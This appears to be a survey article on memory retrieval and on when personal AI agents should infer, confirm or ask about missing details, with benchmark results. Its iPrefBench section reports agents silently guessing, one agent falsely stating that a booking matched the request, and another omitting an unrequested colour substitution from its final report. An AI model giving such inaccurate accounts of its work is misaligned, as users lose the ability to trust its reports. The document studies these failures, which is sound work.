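For "book me my usual restaurant", the first call might list where the user has been eating lately, and whether and why that has changed. The second would search the facts for bookings and the preferences for opinions about restaurants. Given eleven bookings at Harborline, three more recent ones somewhere else, and a remark about a new favorite, the third could infer that "usual" now means the new place. A single search for "usual restaurant" might well return only Harborline.

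Wang and colleagues tested QUMem on PersonaMem, where the system must pick which of four replies best suits the user. With GPT-4o-mini, it got 61.02% right, against 52.99% for Mem0, the best of three existing memory systems. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 70.58% and 63.29%. The request-time stage contributed the most, and removing it lowered the GPT-4o-mini result to 54.51%. QUMem's biggest advantage, almost 17 points, was in applying what it knew about a user to a new situation. It was only 3.4 points better at recognizing the user's latest preference, which is a little disappointing for a system designed to infer the user's current state.

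Choosing a reply is also much easier than carrying out a task. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) gives a phone agent a request such as "order lunch for me today" along with logs of the user's behavior. The agent can't see the user's profile, but it can ask a simulated user questions. On the 86 tasks of this kind, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 11 (12.8%) with Mem0 and 15 (17.4%) with QUMem. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the low totals are not due to memory alone.

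QUMem uses about 1,200 tokens per message at the writing stage, compared with 6,400 for Mem0. QUMem's figure excludes the three extra model calls that the user has to wait for on each request.

### What a summary leaves out

These systems write much of their memory before anyone knows what the user will ask for. In one MemU-Bench task, the plain summary recorded a person's name but not their phone number, so the agent had to find the business card on the phone again before it could call. In another, the summary left out some arrival times, so the agent looked in the app and chose the wrong time.

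*MemSIF* (Luo, Xu and Yang, 2026) measured how hard it is to tell in advance which remarks will matter. It used LoCoMo, a collection of ten long conversations with questions about them. GPT-4o rated how much each remark deserved saving, first given only that remark and the two before it, then again with a later question in view. In 41.55% of the 1,035 cases where a remark turned out to be critical for a question, the remark hadn't clearly looked worth saving at first. The figure is rough because GPT-4o made both ratings, and a system given more of the conversation might judge better.

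Luo and colleagues also tried to measure the damage on 100 questions that depended on such remarks. For each question, they kept only the two, four or eight relevant remarks that had looked most worth saving. The share of necessary facts that could be fully recovered fell from 82% to 44–51%, and the share of correct answers fell from 56% to 31–40%. These drops are hard to reconcile with the procedure. The 100 questions involve only 146 facts in total, so keeping two remarks per question should have lost very little. The questions were also chosen because the problem occurs in them, so the results don't show how large the drop would be for an average question.

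The basic point doesn't depend on those numbers. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses it with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality:

$$I(A; Z) \le I(A; X)$$

A summary of a user's history can never contain more information about the answer to a future question than the history itself, and it usually contains less. Exact values, times, negations and options the user rejected are especially easy to lose. For example, "Looked at Lisbon and Porto, didn't want Porto" can become "interested in Portugal", and an agent that later reads this may suggest Porto.

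Short histories may not need a summary, and using a memory system for them can easily make answers less accurate. The LoCoMo conversations average under 17,000 tokens. When Luo and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the whole conversation, it answered 80.9% of the questions correctly, more than with five of the eight existing memory systems they tested. With Mem0, it answered only 58.5% correctly.

One compromise for longer histories is to condense them but keep the original text. *JustMem* (2026) describes a system that searches short memories first, then follows their links to the source text when answering a question requires details the short version may have lost. MemSIF, by Luo and colleagues, immediately records lasting facts, such as the user's job or family, and leaves the rest in the original conversation. It extracts other information when a question requires it, and adds the result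 to its permanent facts only if several parts of the history support it and similar questions keep coming up. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, MemSIF scored 85.7%, about five points higher than using the full conversation.

### What a search by similarity misses

Keeping the original helps only if the search finds the right part of it. Many systems search with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system computes an embedding for the request and retrieves the memories whose embeddings are closest to it. According to Venkatachary, Google's Personal Intelligence uses this kind of search along with other tools.

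Embeddings can match "somewhere to eat" with "restaurant", but they are less reliable for names, numbers and dates. *MemPro* (2026) reports that removing embeddings from a system that combined several kinds of search lowered its accuracy on LoCoMo from 84.9% to 82.6%, while removing ordinary keyword search instead lowered it to 72.3%. When Liu and colleagues replaced AppMem's retrieval with an embedding search, GPT-5.5's SPL also fell, from 66.9 to 50.5. Their embedding search returned only three entries, though, while AppMem reads every entry for the apps it picks, so the amount of text may explain part of the difference.

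Memories are harder to find when they matter for a request but aren't similar to it in words or topic. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has mentioned a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. The model has learned that macarons contain almond flour, but it can connect this to the allergy only if the search retrieves the allergy note. A search for notes similar to a baking request is unlikely to retrieve it.

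Li and colleagues wrote 125 tasks of this type and hid each fact in the middle of a long series of conversations. GPT-5-mini took the fact into account 84.0% of the time when it appeared alongside the request, but at most 14.4% of the time when one of six memory systems had to retrieve it. Some of the systems could produce nearly all of the facts when asked directly, so the facts were still in memory. In the macaron case, a user who checks the agent by asking "what am I allergic to?" will get the right answer and may trust the agent more than they should.

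A larger embedding model helped only slightly. Letting an agent search repeatedly didn't help much either, because the agent has to guess what to look for. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat owner who asks about lilies as a centerpiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, but the agent won't find the note about the cat unless it guesses that it should search for one. QUMem's first call, which lists the information the system needs, could in principle make such guesses. It could easily guess that a recipe request calls for checking the user's allergies, but the need to check for a cat is much less obvious.

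These results show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Li and colleagues started with 1,000 candidate tasks and discarded the 700 in which the stored fact resembled the request. A task that paired a request for "my usual restaurant" with a note about where the user usually eats would have been discarded.

Other requests need several memories together. To move the meeting, the agent needs both the calendar entry and the message with the new time. A search that scores each memory separately may return three notes about the meeting and leave out the message. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) traces this kind of failure in questions about long conversations. Often the search never found all the evidence. In other cases it did, but a later step discarded some of it before the model wrote its answer. The study's fixes improved the answers only modestly, and even that improvement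 is uncertain because the test used only 108 questions from ten conversations.

For facts like the allergy, Li and colleagues also tested memory without search. After each conversation, a model rewrote a user profile of up to 200 lines, and GPT-5-mini received the whole profile with every request. It used the relevant fact 68.8% of the time. They present this setup as a way to locate the problem and don't recommend it as a design, partly because every request exposes the whole profile to the model. The profile also has limited space, so as the user's history grows, the model has to choose which facts to keep, again before the user makes the requests that might need them.

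## Choosing between a silent inference, a confirmation and a question

Suppose a memory search returns the note "usually eats at Harborline Seafood", which could fill one gap in the user's restaurant request. The agent can book Harborline without checking, show the user "Harborline?" and wait for a yes, or ask which restaurant they want. One way to choose is to compare expected losses. For each option, the agent multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the lowest total.

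### When a guess costs less than a question

Let $p$ be the chance that the inferred value is right on this occasion, $L$ the cost to the user of acting on a wrong value, and $q$ the cost of a question that settles the matter. If the agent simply acts, the user loses nothing with probability $p$ and loses $L$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)L$. A question costs $q$ every time. Inferring is therefore cheaper than asking when

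$$(1-p)L < q, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{q}{L}$$

In this invented example, the unit of burden on the user is one question, so $q = 1$. The agent is 90% sure that the restaurant is Harborline, and a table at the wrong restaurant would bother the user as much as eight questions. Acting without asking has an expected burden of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the agent should infer. It is only 60% sure that the party size is two, and a wrong size would bother the user as much as five questions. The expected burden of acting is 0.4 × 5 = 2, so it should ask. If a mistake on a non-refundable flight is as bad as 100 questions, even an agent that is 98% sure should ask, because the expected burden of acting is 0.02 × 100 = 2.

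The confidence thresholds for acting without asking are 0.875 for the restaurant, 0.8 for the party size and 0.99 for the flight. The agent should therefore fill in the restaurant but ask about the flight, even though the flight is the detail it is surest of. With a single threshold of 0.95, it would ask unnecessarily about the restaurant and leave the flight unconfirmed. If a mistake is less trouble for the user than a question, as when the agent opens the wrong one of two map apps, the threshold falls below zero and the agent should never ask.

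The rule assumes that the user remembers the answer, but sometimes they don't. The answer also has to affect what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test of this, in which a solver computes how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if a given fact stayed unknown. The test includes control facts that don't change the best plan. If an agent doesn't know whether the user is bringing one friend or two, but the restaurant's smallest table seats four, it can probably book without finding out.

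The rule also applies only to getting the details right. The agent still needs permission to book or pay, even when $p$ is high.

### Showing the guess before acting on it

Proposing the inferred value costs the user a moment to check it, $c$, plus the effort of correcting it, $r$, if it is wrong:

$$c + (1-p)\,r$$

With $c = 0.3$ and $r = 1$, proposing Harborline has an expected loss of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, compared with 0.8 for acting silently and 1 for asking. Proposing is also the best option for the party size and the flight. Proposing is better than asking an open question whenever $p$ is above 0.3, and acting silently is better for the restaurant only if the agent is more than about 96% sure.

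This seems to suggest that an agent should propose nearly everything. But the formula assumes that the user notices every wrong proposal. If they notice only a fraction $d$ of them, the rest go through at full cost:

$$c + (1-p)\,\big[\,d\,r + (1-d)\,L\,\big]$$

| Gap | $p$ | $L$ | Act silently | Ask | Propose, user notices every error | Propose, user notices half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 0.9 | 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
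| Party size | 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Non-refundable flight | 0.98 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.31 |

If users catch only half of the errors, the agent should go back to asking about the party size and the flight. Wrong flights are rare in this example, but an unnoticed one does so much harm that users need to catch about two thirds of them for proposing a flight to be better than asking.

Users don't always catch such errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of twelve people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

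The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. Those who missed an error were more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the ordinary interface. So showing users a line such as "Assumed: two people" does not guarantee that they will consider whether it is true.

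Other evidence is more encouraging. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people supervised commercial agents through 40 tasks and missed an existing error in five. Two of these involved a hotel that was slightly too expensive but had better transport links, so it's debatable whether the agent had made a mistake.

Users can presumably spot a wrong restaurant more easily than a wrong aquarium price, because they already know where they want to eat. But people also tap "Confirm" out of habit. To answer an open question such as "How many people?", they at least have to think of a number.

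### Several gaps in one request

An agent that is 90% sure of each of five independent details gets all five right only 59% of the time, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Suppose that any wrong detail spoils the booking, which counts as a loss of 8, and that sending the user a message about one detail counts as a loss of 1. Silently inferring one detail has an expected loss of 0.8, so it is better than asking when each detail is considered separately. Silently inferring all five has an expected loss of about 3.3. One message covering all five would be better, even though it might count as a loss of 2 because it takes longer to read and answer.

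Asking about five gaps doesn't take the user five times the effort of asking about one, because much of the effort comes from the interruption. The user has to stop what they are doing and think about tomorrow's dinner, and once they have, giving a second detail takes little extra effort. Two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they would like the agent to ask its questions together in a single interruption.

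One answer can also settle details the agent didn't ask about. If the user replies "six of us, it's my mother's birthday", the agent learns the party size and has reason to doubt that the usual restaurant and time are right. The five details therefore aren't independent. The agent will probably get them all right on an ordinary evening and may get several wrong at once on an unusual one, so the chance of getting all five right is higher than 59%. For the same reason, "Is this a regular dinner?" may be a more useful question than one about any single detail.

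Zhou and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to agents that carry out long tasks. In their model, the chance that everything is still correct is the product of the success probabilities of all the steps since the user last checked. If a check reveals a problem, the user goes back through the steps to find and correct the first error, and the agent redoes the work from there. They schedule the checks to minimize the expected total time.

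In one example, the five steps of a task succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and checking, searching and redoing a step all take the same time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth. It skips the fourth because the last two steps are fairly reliable and little work remains that an error could waste.

Forty-eight people tried this schedule with a simulated agent whose errors the researchers had fixed in advance. They finished 13.5% faster with it than with checking only at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. In the model, however, a step counts as correct once the user has approved it, the same optimistic assumption as in the simple formula for confirmation.

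### LookOut and the two thresholds

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces current work on clarifying questions back to the theory, from the 1950s and 1960s, of what information is worth to a decision-maker. Using expected utility to decide whether a software assistant should act, ask or do nothing goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Maes and Kozierok's earlier agents had a threshold for suggesting and a higher one for acting, but users had to set both. Horvitz showed how to derive such thresholds from the value of each outcome.

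His system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz writes this as $p(G \mid E)$, the probability of the goal $G$ given the evidence $E$ in the message. Each combination of what the system does and what the user wants has a utility between 0 and 1. The expected utility of acting is

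$$eu(A \mid E) = p(G \mid E)\,u(A, G) + [1 - p(G \mid E)]\,u(A, \neg G)$$

Here $u(A, G)$ is the value of acting when the user wants the service, and $u(A, \neg G)$ is the value of acting when they don't. The expected utility of not acting has the same form, with $\neg A$ in place of $A$. Setting the two equal and solving for the probability gives the threshold above which acting is better:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A, \neg G) - u(A, \neg G)}{[u(\neg A, \neg G) - u(A, \neg G)] + [u(A, G) - u(\neg A, G)]}$$

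The numerator is the harm done by an unwanted action, and the denominator is that harm plus the benefit of a wanted one. The more harm an unwanted action does compared with the benefit of a wanted one, the surer the system needs to be.

Horvitz then adds the option of asking, which he calls dialog. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but when the user wants the action, asking first is slightly worse than just acting. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0.2 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants it and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. LookOut should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is below about 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75.

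These thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating hard on something else, because an unwanted window does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. Users could change the utilities or set the thresholds directly.

LookOut also made its mistakes less disruptive. When it created an appointment, it filled in the fields but left the user to edit and save them, so even its "act" option was close to a proposal in a present-day agent. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week instead of guessing. It waited before offering help, and waited longer for longer messages, because people wanted to finish reading first. Horvitz wanted it to behave like "an intuitive, courteous butler", and Yorke-Smith and colleagues echoed the phrase in the title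 of their paper ten years later.

The probability in LookOut's equations is the chance that the user wants to schedule something. A separate analysis of the text supplied the date and time. When a user says "book me my usual restaurant", they obviously want a booking, so doing nothing is rarely sensible. The agent is uncertain about which values to fill in, and it needs a probability for each one.

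### Why the booking log doesn't contain the probability

Here $p$ is the chance that the user wants Harborline tomorrow, which can differ from Harborline's share of the user's past dinner bookings (11 of the last 14, or 0.79). The word "usual" in the request raises $p$ well above 0.79, because a user who wanted to try somewhere new wouldn't say it. If the three other bookings are the three most recent, $p$ is much lower. A calendar entry reading "anniversary" should also change $p$, even though the booking log is the same.

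The party size shows the problem more clearly. Even thirty Fridays in a row with a table for two don't help the agent predict how many people will come on the Friday when the user's parents visit. Mistakes are probably also most harmful on unusual occasions. Booking a table for two is a nuisance when a third friend turns up on a normal evening, but it can ruin a birthday dinner for eight. An agent that multiplies the average error rate by the average harm will therefore underestimate the risk of acting silently.

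Frequency can mislead the agent even when the occasion is ordinary, because the user's most frequent choice may reflect a preference that is irrelevant to the request. *PersonaTrail* (2026) tests whether web agents can infer preferences from browsing histories. One of its users repeatedly clicks both "Mystery" and "Ratings>6.0" on the same movie site, and the counts don't show which matters for a new request. Choosing the most frequent option worked well only when the test also supplied the relevant type of preference, and then it was right about 78% to 86% of the time.

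An agent might do better by counting how often its inferences are right. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a Beta–Bernoulli model, a standard method, to do this for the steps of a task. The model keeps one count of successes and one of failures, starts both at values that reflect what is already known, and uses the share of successes as its estimate. If both counts start at 1 and the user then accepts eight proposals and rejects two, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75.

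The method needs accurate feedback. An agent that proposes a value for the user to confirm learns each time whether it was right, unless the user overlooks an error. If it acts silently instead, it learns only about the mistakes that users report. An agent that treats no complaint as success will then overestimate how often it is right and act silently even more often.

### Asking the model how sure it is

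A language model can consider the whole situation, including the wording of the request and the calendar entry, so it could in principle give a better probability than a count. For the cost rule to work, the model has to be *calibrated*, meaning that inferences it gives an 80% probability should be right about 80% of the time.

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested this on real behavior in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*. They asked models to predict whether a user of the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu would like or dislike a reader comment, given between 3 and 71 of that user's earlier reactions. The model answered 1 or 0, and its confidence was the probability it assigned to that answer. The researchers don't expect perfect predictions, because the same person may react differently to similar comments on different days, for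 reasons such as offline events that the data don't contain.

The comparison method used only the share of likes in the user's own log and was right 59.0% of the time. That is a modest result, since 61% of all reactions in the data were likes. Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, was right even less often, at 53.6%. Its average confidence was nearly as high when it was wrong (0.72) as when it was right (0.75).

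Under the cost rule, this overconfidence makes the agent act when it should ask. Suppose a mistake is as bad as three questions. The model's average confidence is about 0.74, which gives an expected cost of 0.26 × 3 ≈ 0.8 questions. That is less than one question, so the agent would act. Its real error rate of 46% gives an expected cost of 0.46 × 3 ≈ 1.4 questions, so it should have asked.

Fine-tuning the model on the reactions of 3,247 other users raised its accuracy on new users to 75.8%. It also cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which researchers call expected calibration error, from 0.20 to 0.006. With confidence that reliable, the rule would give sensible answers on average. Individual errors would still be hard to spot, because the tuned model's confidence was still 66% when it was wrong, against 78% when it was right.

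The result comes from one model family on one website, and Schwager and colleagues don't claim that it carries over to other kinds of behavior. Larger commercial models may be better calibrated, but this can be hard to check. The researchers also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which was right 68.7% of the time without tuning, but they couldn't measure its calibration because Google doesn't give outside users the model's underlying probabilities.

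A developer can instead ask such a model to state its confidence in words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence rises with accuracy on general test questions but changes too little with the difficulty of the task. Models also tend to round to the nearest 5%, as people do. That is precise enough for choosing a restaurant, but for the non-refundable flight, where the threshold is 0.99, answers of 95% or 100% can't separate cases where the agent should ask from cases where it should act.

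### Agents that estimate what a question is worth

The simple rule assumes that a question removes all doubt, but many questions only narrow the possibilities. An agent may also have several questions to choose from. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model estimate how much each question would improve the final decision.

The model first lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. This set of probabilities is the agent's belief, $b$. $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action the agent could take right now. For each candidate question, the model then imagines the possible answers $y$, estimates how likely each one is, and works out what it would believe after hearing it, $b_y$. The value of information of question $x$ is the expected improvement:

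$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent asks the best question if the question's value exceeds the burden of asking it, and otherwise acts without asking. If the answer is certain to settle the matter and a wrong action causes a loss of $L$, the question's value is $(1-p)L$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent would act correctly without asking. The method then reduces to the simple rule of asking when $(1-p)L$ exceeds the burden of asking.

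Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, online shopping with vague requests, and flight booking. The flight task is closest to a personal agent's work. The agent sees a user's last five flight choices and has to predict which of three new flights the user will prefer, but it can ask questions first. The method matched or beat the best competing strategy in 18 of 20 conditions. The competing strategies included asking until the agent's confidence passed a fixed threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each condition.

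It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash that mixed animal guessing with medical diagnosis, it lost at the two highest penalties. At the highest, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so the model presumably overestimated how much its questions would help.

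In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) add the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it acts. Their system, REVOIR, compares the value of asking with the value of acting and possibly being corrected. In a test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answers. None of the other methods did so in a comparison that used a small Llama model. Asking less is right for a restaurant booking that the user can change with one tap.

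REVOIR also did better than a model fine-tuned to ask useful questions. Both were tested in ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where the agent prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The fine-tuned model satisfied 44% of the preferences. REVOIR used the same base model without fine-tuning and, with examples of other users in its prompt, satisfied 56% to 59% while asking about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions.

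This result favors calculating over training, but it concerns one fine-tuning method and an older model, Llama 3.1 70B. Other methods train with different rewards. For example, *IntentRL* (2026) describes training research assistants with reinforcement learning that penalizes repeated and off-topic questions.

When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort, the model asked for very few clarifications, and its answers didn't consistently improve. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to refine an answer to whichever interpretation it had already picked.

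Some agents ask questions without weighing the burden on the user. *ReInAgent* (Jia, He et al., 2025) describes a phone agent that lists the details a task requires, takes what it can from the instruction, and asks the user for the rest. It completed more tasks with missing or conflicting details than an earlier agent that didn't ask. But if a user said "my usual restaurant", it would ask for the name even if the booking history showed it.

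The experiments with REVOIR and the value-of-information method used simulated users or fixed datasets, and neither gave the agent months of a real user's bookings. They show that the calculation can work when the model's list of possibilities is reasonable. It's less clear how well a model can estimate the probability that a particular user wants Harborline tomorrow.

### What a question costs

These methods also need a value for $q$, and researchers mostly just choose one, though it depends on who the user is and what they are doing. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around four simulated users modeled on characters from two television comedies. Each has 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, including how it asks for information and how much it does on its own. In 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference, the user wants one thing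 at work and another in private life. The researchers filled in some of these settings themselves, so the number doesn't measure how much real people vary, but the pattern is plausible. Someone might let an agent move a work meeting but still want to approve every message to their family.

The agent therefore has to learn $q$ from experience too, and current memory systems are bad at this. After up to 99 sessions with a user, agents that searched their memories for relevant notes chose the user's preferred behavior no better than agents with no memory. Users rarely say "stop asking me this" and instead show it through small reactions spread over many sessions, which a search for notes about a restaurant booking is unlikely to find. Memory kept in files did help, but agents using it also applied preferences in the wrong settings.

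A stored answer can also be useful more than once, which changes the calculation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of a seat preference that costs 0.15 to ask about and improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers one booking at a time will never ask, because it would lose 0.10 each time. Over four bookings, though, the answer is worth 0.20, so asking once pays off. In general, a question is worth asking if

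$$n\,g > C$$

where $n$ is the expected number of future uses, $g$ the gain from each and $C$ the cost of asking, including the user's reluctance to disclose the information.

In a simulated benchmark, about a third of the preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the agent would use the answer repeatedly over 20 tasks. An agent that considered only the current task when deciding whether to ask learned 5% of these preferences, while one that counted future uses learned 80%. But agents that asked about every unknown preference had a lower net benefit than agents that never asked, because many of the answers weren't useful enough to justify the effort, so these results don't support starting with a long questionnaire. Future use also doesn't add to the value of asking how many people are coming to dinner tomorrow, since the answer applies only to that dinner.

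## How many questions inference saves, and what agents still fail to ask

An agent with no record of the user would have to ask about every gap in a request. Ning and colleagues, at Ohio State University and Apple, built iPrefBench to count how many of those questions the user's history can save. They labeled every missing detail in the test as inferable or ask-only, so they can tell when an agent asks for something it could have inferred and when it fails to ask for something it had no way of knowing.

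The test has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps, which hold the data of one invented user, Jordan Avery. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events, such as a transfer to savings or a message about brunch, each written as a dated sentence. It can tap, type and swipe, and can send Jordan a question at any point. A language model plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks. In one task, Jordan wants to pay back a friend who bought their tickets to a show. The log doesn't identify the friend or the price, so the agent has to ask about both to learn that it should send Theo Nguyen $85.

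The average task leaves out 1.98 details that the agent can infer and 0.89 that it can only learn by asking. An agent that inferred perfectly would therefore ask 0.89 questions per task instead of the 2.87 needed to ask about everything, a reduction of 69%. In 54 of the 130 tasks, such an agent wouldn't have to ask anything.

Those proportions reflect how the designers built the test, so they don't show how often agents can handle real requests without asking a question. Human reviewers checked each missing detail, and where the history gave weak or mixed evidence for a preference, they edited it until the evidence was clear. Real histories contain plenty of weak and mixed evidence. For details the agent could learn only by asking, the reviewers also tried to choose values that differ from the app's defaults, so a booking app that assumes a party of two will be right more often in real life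 than in the test.

### What the agents asked

Ning and colleagues score an agent's questions in the spirit of Grice's maxim of quantity, which calls for enough information but no more. They use two measures:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{ask-only details the agent asked about}}{\text{all ask-only details}}$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{ask-only details the agent asked about}}{\text{all its requests for information}}$$

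Suppose an agent responds to the restaurant request with "Which restaurant, and at what time?" The time and the party size are both ask-only, and the agent asked only for the time, so its recall is 50%. The booking history shows the restaurant, so only one of the agent's two requests was needed, and its precision is also 50%. If it then asks for the time again, precision falls to 33%, because the repeat counts as a third, unneeded request.

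The table shows how seven agents did. The last two columns follow from the published percentages, which imply 113 ask-only details in all.

| Agent | Tasks fully right | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details asked about | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 50 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 29 | 19 |
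| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 27 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 18 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 29 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 12 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 24 | 10 |

Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as placing an order or making a reservation, so it could operate the phone. But it succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, because success required every detail to be what Jordan wanted. It asked about 44% of the details it couldn't know, the highest recall of the seven.

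Opus 5 also saved Jordan a lot of questions. It made only 26 needless requests in 130 tasks and got about three quarters of the inferable details right, or roughly one and a half per task. For the remaining half a detail per task, asking would have worked better than inferring, even though the evidence was in the log.

Agents sometimes guessed details correctly instead of asking. Kimi K3 asked about only 16% of the ask-only details but got 39% of them right. The two figures are averaged over tasks differently, so the gap between them isn't an exact count of lucky guesses, but it is too wide for averaging alone to explain. A user who sees only the finished booking can't tell whether the agent had evidence for the party size or guessed it.

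The agents' main weakness was deciding whether to ask. Their prompt told them to use the history first, and to ask or confirm instead of guessing when a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it confidently. When they did ask, nearly all of their messages were specific and easy to answer. The main flaw was that some didn't list the available options, such as the colors in stock.

### Four ways to get a detail wrong

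Ning and colleagues read all 175 failed runs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. They found a mistake about the user's wishes in 89% of Sonnet's failures and 84% of Qwen's. They sorted these mistakes by whether the detail was inferable or ask-only, and by whether the agent had noticed it was missing.

In a *silent default*, the agent never notices that an ask-only detail is unresolved. One agent had to book a round trip for "a few days coming up". It kept the dates the app had filled in and booked the flights.

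Ning and colleagues use the term *silent guess* only for cases where the agent notices an ask-only detail is missing and fills it in anyway. In one example, Jordan asked for a ride with friends, and the agent assumed a group of at most four. There were five people, so the car was one seat short. In its reasoning, Qwen often considered whether to ask, then justified guessing instead. Instructing the agent to notice missing details wouldn't help in such cases, because it has already noticed them.

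A *missed inference* occurs when an agent fails to notice that the user's history already answers a question. Jordan always chooses a type of seat when booking a restaurant, and usually sits at the bar in an izakaya, a Japanese pub. When an agent booked an izakaya for Jordan, it left the seating at "No Preference". It also accepted the app's party size of two and the first available time, 7:00, though Jordan wanted a booking for three at 7:30. The agent then stated that everything matched the request and confirmed the booking.

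In a *wrong inference*, the agent consults the history and misreads it. One agent was asked to start recording Jordan's "usual morning workout". It found many morning runs in the log and started recording a run, but Jordan had switched to cycling in the past month. An agent that looked only at the most recent entries would have got this right, but it would choose wrongly for a user who usually ran and had cycled for a week because of a sore knee.

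The test also includes 34 tasks with a deliberate complication. In 11 of them, the user asks for something that goes against their habit, as when someone who always takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one. In 10, the user's preference has recently changed. In both groups, the agents got fewer details right than they did overall but carried out the actions about as well as usual.

In the other 13 tasks, where Jordan's preferred option is unavailable, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent got more ask-only details right. Agents may ask about an out-of-stock item but not about a party size the app has already filled in because only the out-of-stock item stops them from continuing.

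Agents sometimes failed to ask a question even when they hit a visible obstacle. One agent couldn't find the ribeye steak from an earlier Costco order. It tried ten different searches and ran out of steps with an empty cart, though Jordan would have accepted a strip steak from another store. Another agent had to reorder a cream-colored tumbler and bought it in Rose Quartz, when Jordan would have taken black. In its final message, the agent reported the reorder but didn't mention the color.

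### More history, fewer questions

Ning and colleagues then varied how much of the log the agent could read. They selected the most relevant events with an embedding search, using the task instruction as the query. With no history, Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right, perhaps because some of the apps show past orders. It got 63% right with the 50 most relevant events, and giving it the full log did not improve on that.

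Fifty events are less than 2% of Jordan's log, but for these tasks they were as useful as the full log. Similarity search did better here than the earlier example of the nut allergy and the macaron recipe would suggest, probably because most of iPrefBench's requests resemble the relevant records, as a dinner request resembles past dinner bookings.

More history also made agents ask fewer questions, and a larger share of the questions they did ask were necessary. But as Qwen's history grew, its recall fell from 33.6% (about 38 of the 113 ask-only details) to 21.2% (about 24). None of those details were in the log, so the added history could not have answered the questions Qwen skipped.

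This is probably because a long history almost always contains something that looks like an answer. An agent that has never seen Jordan's bookings has no basis for choosing a party size, but one that has seen a dozen bookings for two can make a plausible case for two. Ning and colleagues found that Qwen read too much into past behavior in this way. The agent therefore spares the user some unnecessary questions but also skips some it should have asked.

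### Making the agent ask first

One remedy is to have the agent ask its questions before using the phone. Ning and colleagues added a phase before each task in which the agent reads the request and the log, lists the details it can't settle, and asks about them. They tested this with two of the seven models.

| | Tasks fully right | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
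|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| with questions first | 53.8% | 73.9% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| with questions first | 35.4% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

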